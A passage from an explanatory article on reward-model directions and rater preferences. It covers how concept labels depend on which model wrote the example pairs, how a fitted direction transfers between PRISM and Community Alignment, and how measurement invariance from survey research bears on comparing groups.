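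Two directions with low cosine similarity can still score answers similarly if they differ mainly on features that vary little across answers. Suppose one fit gives weights of 3 and 2 to two uncorrelated features, and another gives 3 and −2. The cosine similarity of the weights is 0.38. But if the standard deviation of the first feature across answers is three times that of the second, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.91. The second feature's weight has opposite signs in the two fits, but the same answer in a pair usually scores higher under both.

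This is reassuring for someone who wants to predict choices between similar answers. But a chatbot trained on one of these scores could produce answers with far more of the second feature than any in the data, and the two fits would give those answers very different scores. An analyst who interprets the direction from its components would also describe the two halves of the raters as wanting different things.

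### Names that depend on who wrote the examples

Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared direction with directions for 11 named concepts to find out what it rewards. For each concept, they had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in that quality, then used the average difference between the answers' embeddings as the concept's direction. The shared direction was closest to confidence, with a cosine similarity of 0.077. That is more than chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions, but the confidence direction accounts for only 0.6 percent of the shared direction's squared length.

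They then created six of the concept directions twice, giving the same instructions to two different language models.

| Concept | Cosine similarity between the two directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

The average similarity is 0.67. Random variation in the examples doesn't explain the disagreement, because directions from two halves of the same model's examples had an average similarity of about 0.95. For repetition, the two directions pointed in partly opposite ways, although both sets of examples looked correct. The models had presumably varied something else along with repetition, so the omitted-attribute problem can also affect the tools researchers use to name attributes.

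Different names can also refer to nearly the same direction. In the original set of 11, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a similarity of 0.98. A list of concepts that match a reward model may therefore contain far fewer distinct concepts than names. Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging each concept's direction over several language models, or at least reporting which model wrote the examples.

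### Moving to another dataset

A direction that works for new raters in one dataset may still predict poorly in another. The shared direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8 percent of choices in Community Alignment, while the direction fitted to Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5 percent. The pretrained reward model predicted 63.6 percent, so fitting it to PRISM's raters made its predictions worse for Community Alignment's raters.

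We can't tell from this whether the two groups want different things. The answers in PRISM differ mostly in style and willingness to engage, while those in Community Alignment differ mostly in content, so the model could learn little from PRISM about the differences that mattered in Community Alignment. To compare the two groups' preferences, researchers would have to show both groups the same answers.

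Comparisons within one dataset come closer to this. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment raters' preferences about environmental advice varied with their country and politics, and their preferences about lists and paragraphs varied with age, gender and education. But raters started their own conversations, so groups may have asked about different subjects. For example, environmental advice would be relevant more often for a group that asked more about travel.

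### Whether a factor means the same in every group

Comparisons between groups require what survey researchers call measurement invariance, which means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in every group.

In a factor model, each item has a loading on the factor and a baseline, the score expected from someone whose position on the factor is zero. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of invariance:

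- With configural invariance, the same items belong to the same factors in every group.
- With metric invariance, the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how the factor relates to other things, such as age.
- With scalar invariance, the baselines are equal too, so researchers can compare the groups' averages.

Suppose people in two countries score how much they like greetings, encouragement and emoji, and the average taste for warmth is the same in both. In one country emoji seem unprofessional, which lowers everyone's emoji score by 1.5 points. The average over the three items is then 0.5 points lower there, and an analyst who assumes scalar invariance (that each item has the same baseline in both countries) will conclude that people there care less about warmth. To test the assumption, the analyst fits the model with separate baselines for each country, then with equal ones,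 and checks whether the fit gets much worse.

Political scientists have argued about this condition for years. The World Values Survey records attitudes in many countries toward subjects such as religion, obedience, gender equality and divorce. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel combined the answers into scales for comparing countries, including Welzel's index of "emancipative values", which covers support for personal freedom and equal opportunities. In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the scales with factor models for several groups at once and concluded that most countries' scores weren't comparable.

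Welzel and Inglehart replied in the same year that this was the wrong test. In their view, the index combines several things that theory says belong together, rather than measuring a hidden trait that makes people answer all the questions alike, so the answers don't need to correlate within every country. They argued that the index should instead be judged by whether a country's average score is related to the things it should predict, such as democratic institutions.

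Welzel and colleagues later added that when nearly everybody in a country gives the same answer to a question, the answer can't correlate much with anything. If 2 percent of people approve of one thing and 50 percent approve of another, the correlation between the two answers can't exceed 0.14, however people understand the questions. Similarly, the correlation between coherence and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 fell when almost all the answers became coherent. A failed test of invariance therefore doesn't prove that people in different countries understand the questions differently.

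This is a good objection to treating every failed test as a difference in meaning, but it doesn't make the averages comparable. In the emoji example, the lower average would still misrepresent how much people in that country like warmth. It might predict national outcomes well if emoji happened to seem unprofessional mainly in richer countries. That would be enough for forecasting those outcomes, but not for finding out whether two populations value the same thing.

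The problem takes a slightly different form in reward models. A learned feature is calculated from the text, so an answer has the same value for every reader, even though people may perceive the answer differently. Suppose a feature labeled "warmth" responds mainly to emoji, and one group of raters gives it a weight of zero. These raters may not care about warmth, or they may want warmth but not find emoji warm. Their choices fit both explanations.

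Researchers could distinguish them by asking both groups to rate how warm the same answers are, separately from which answers they prefer. If the groups agree about which answers are warm, their different weights reflect different preferences. If they disagree, a chatbot needs a different way of being warm for each group, which changing the weight on the existing feature won't provide.
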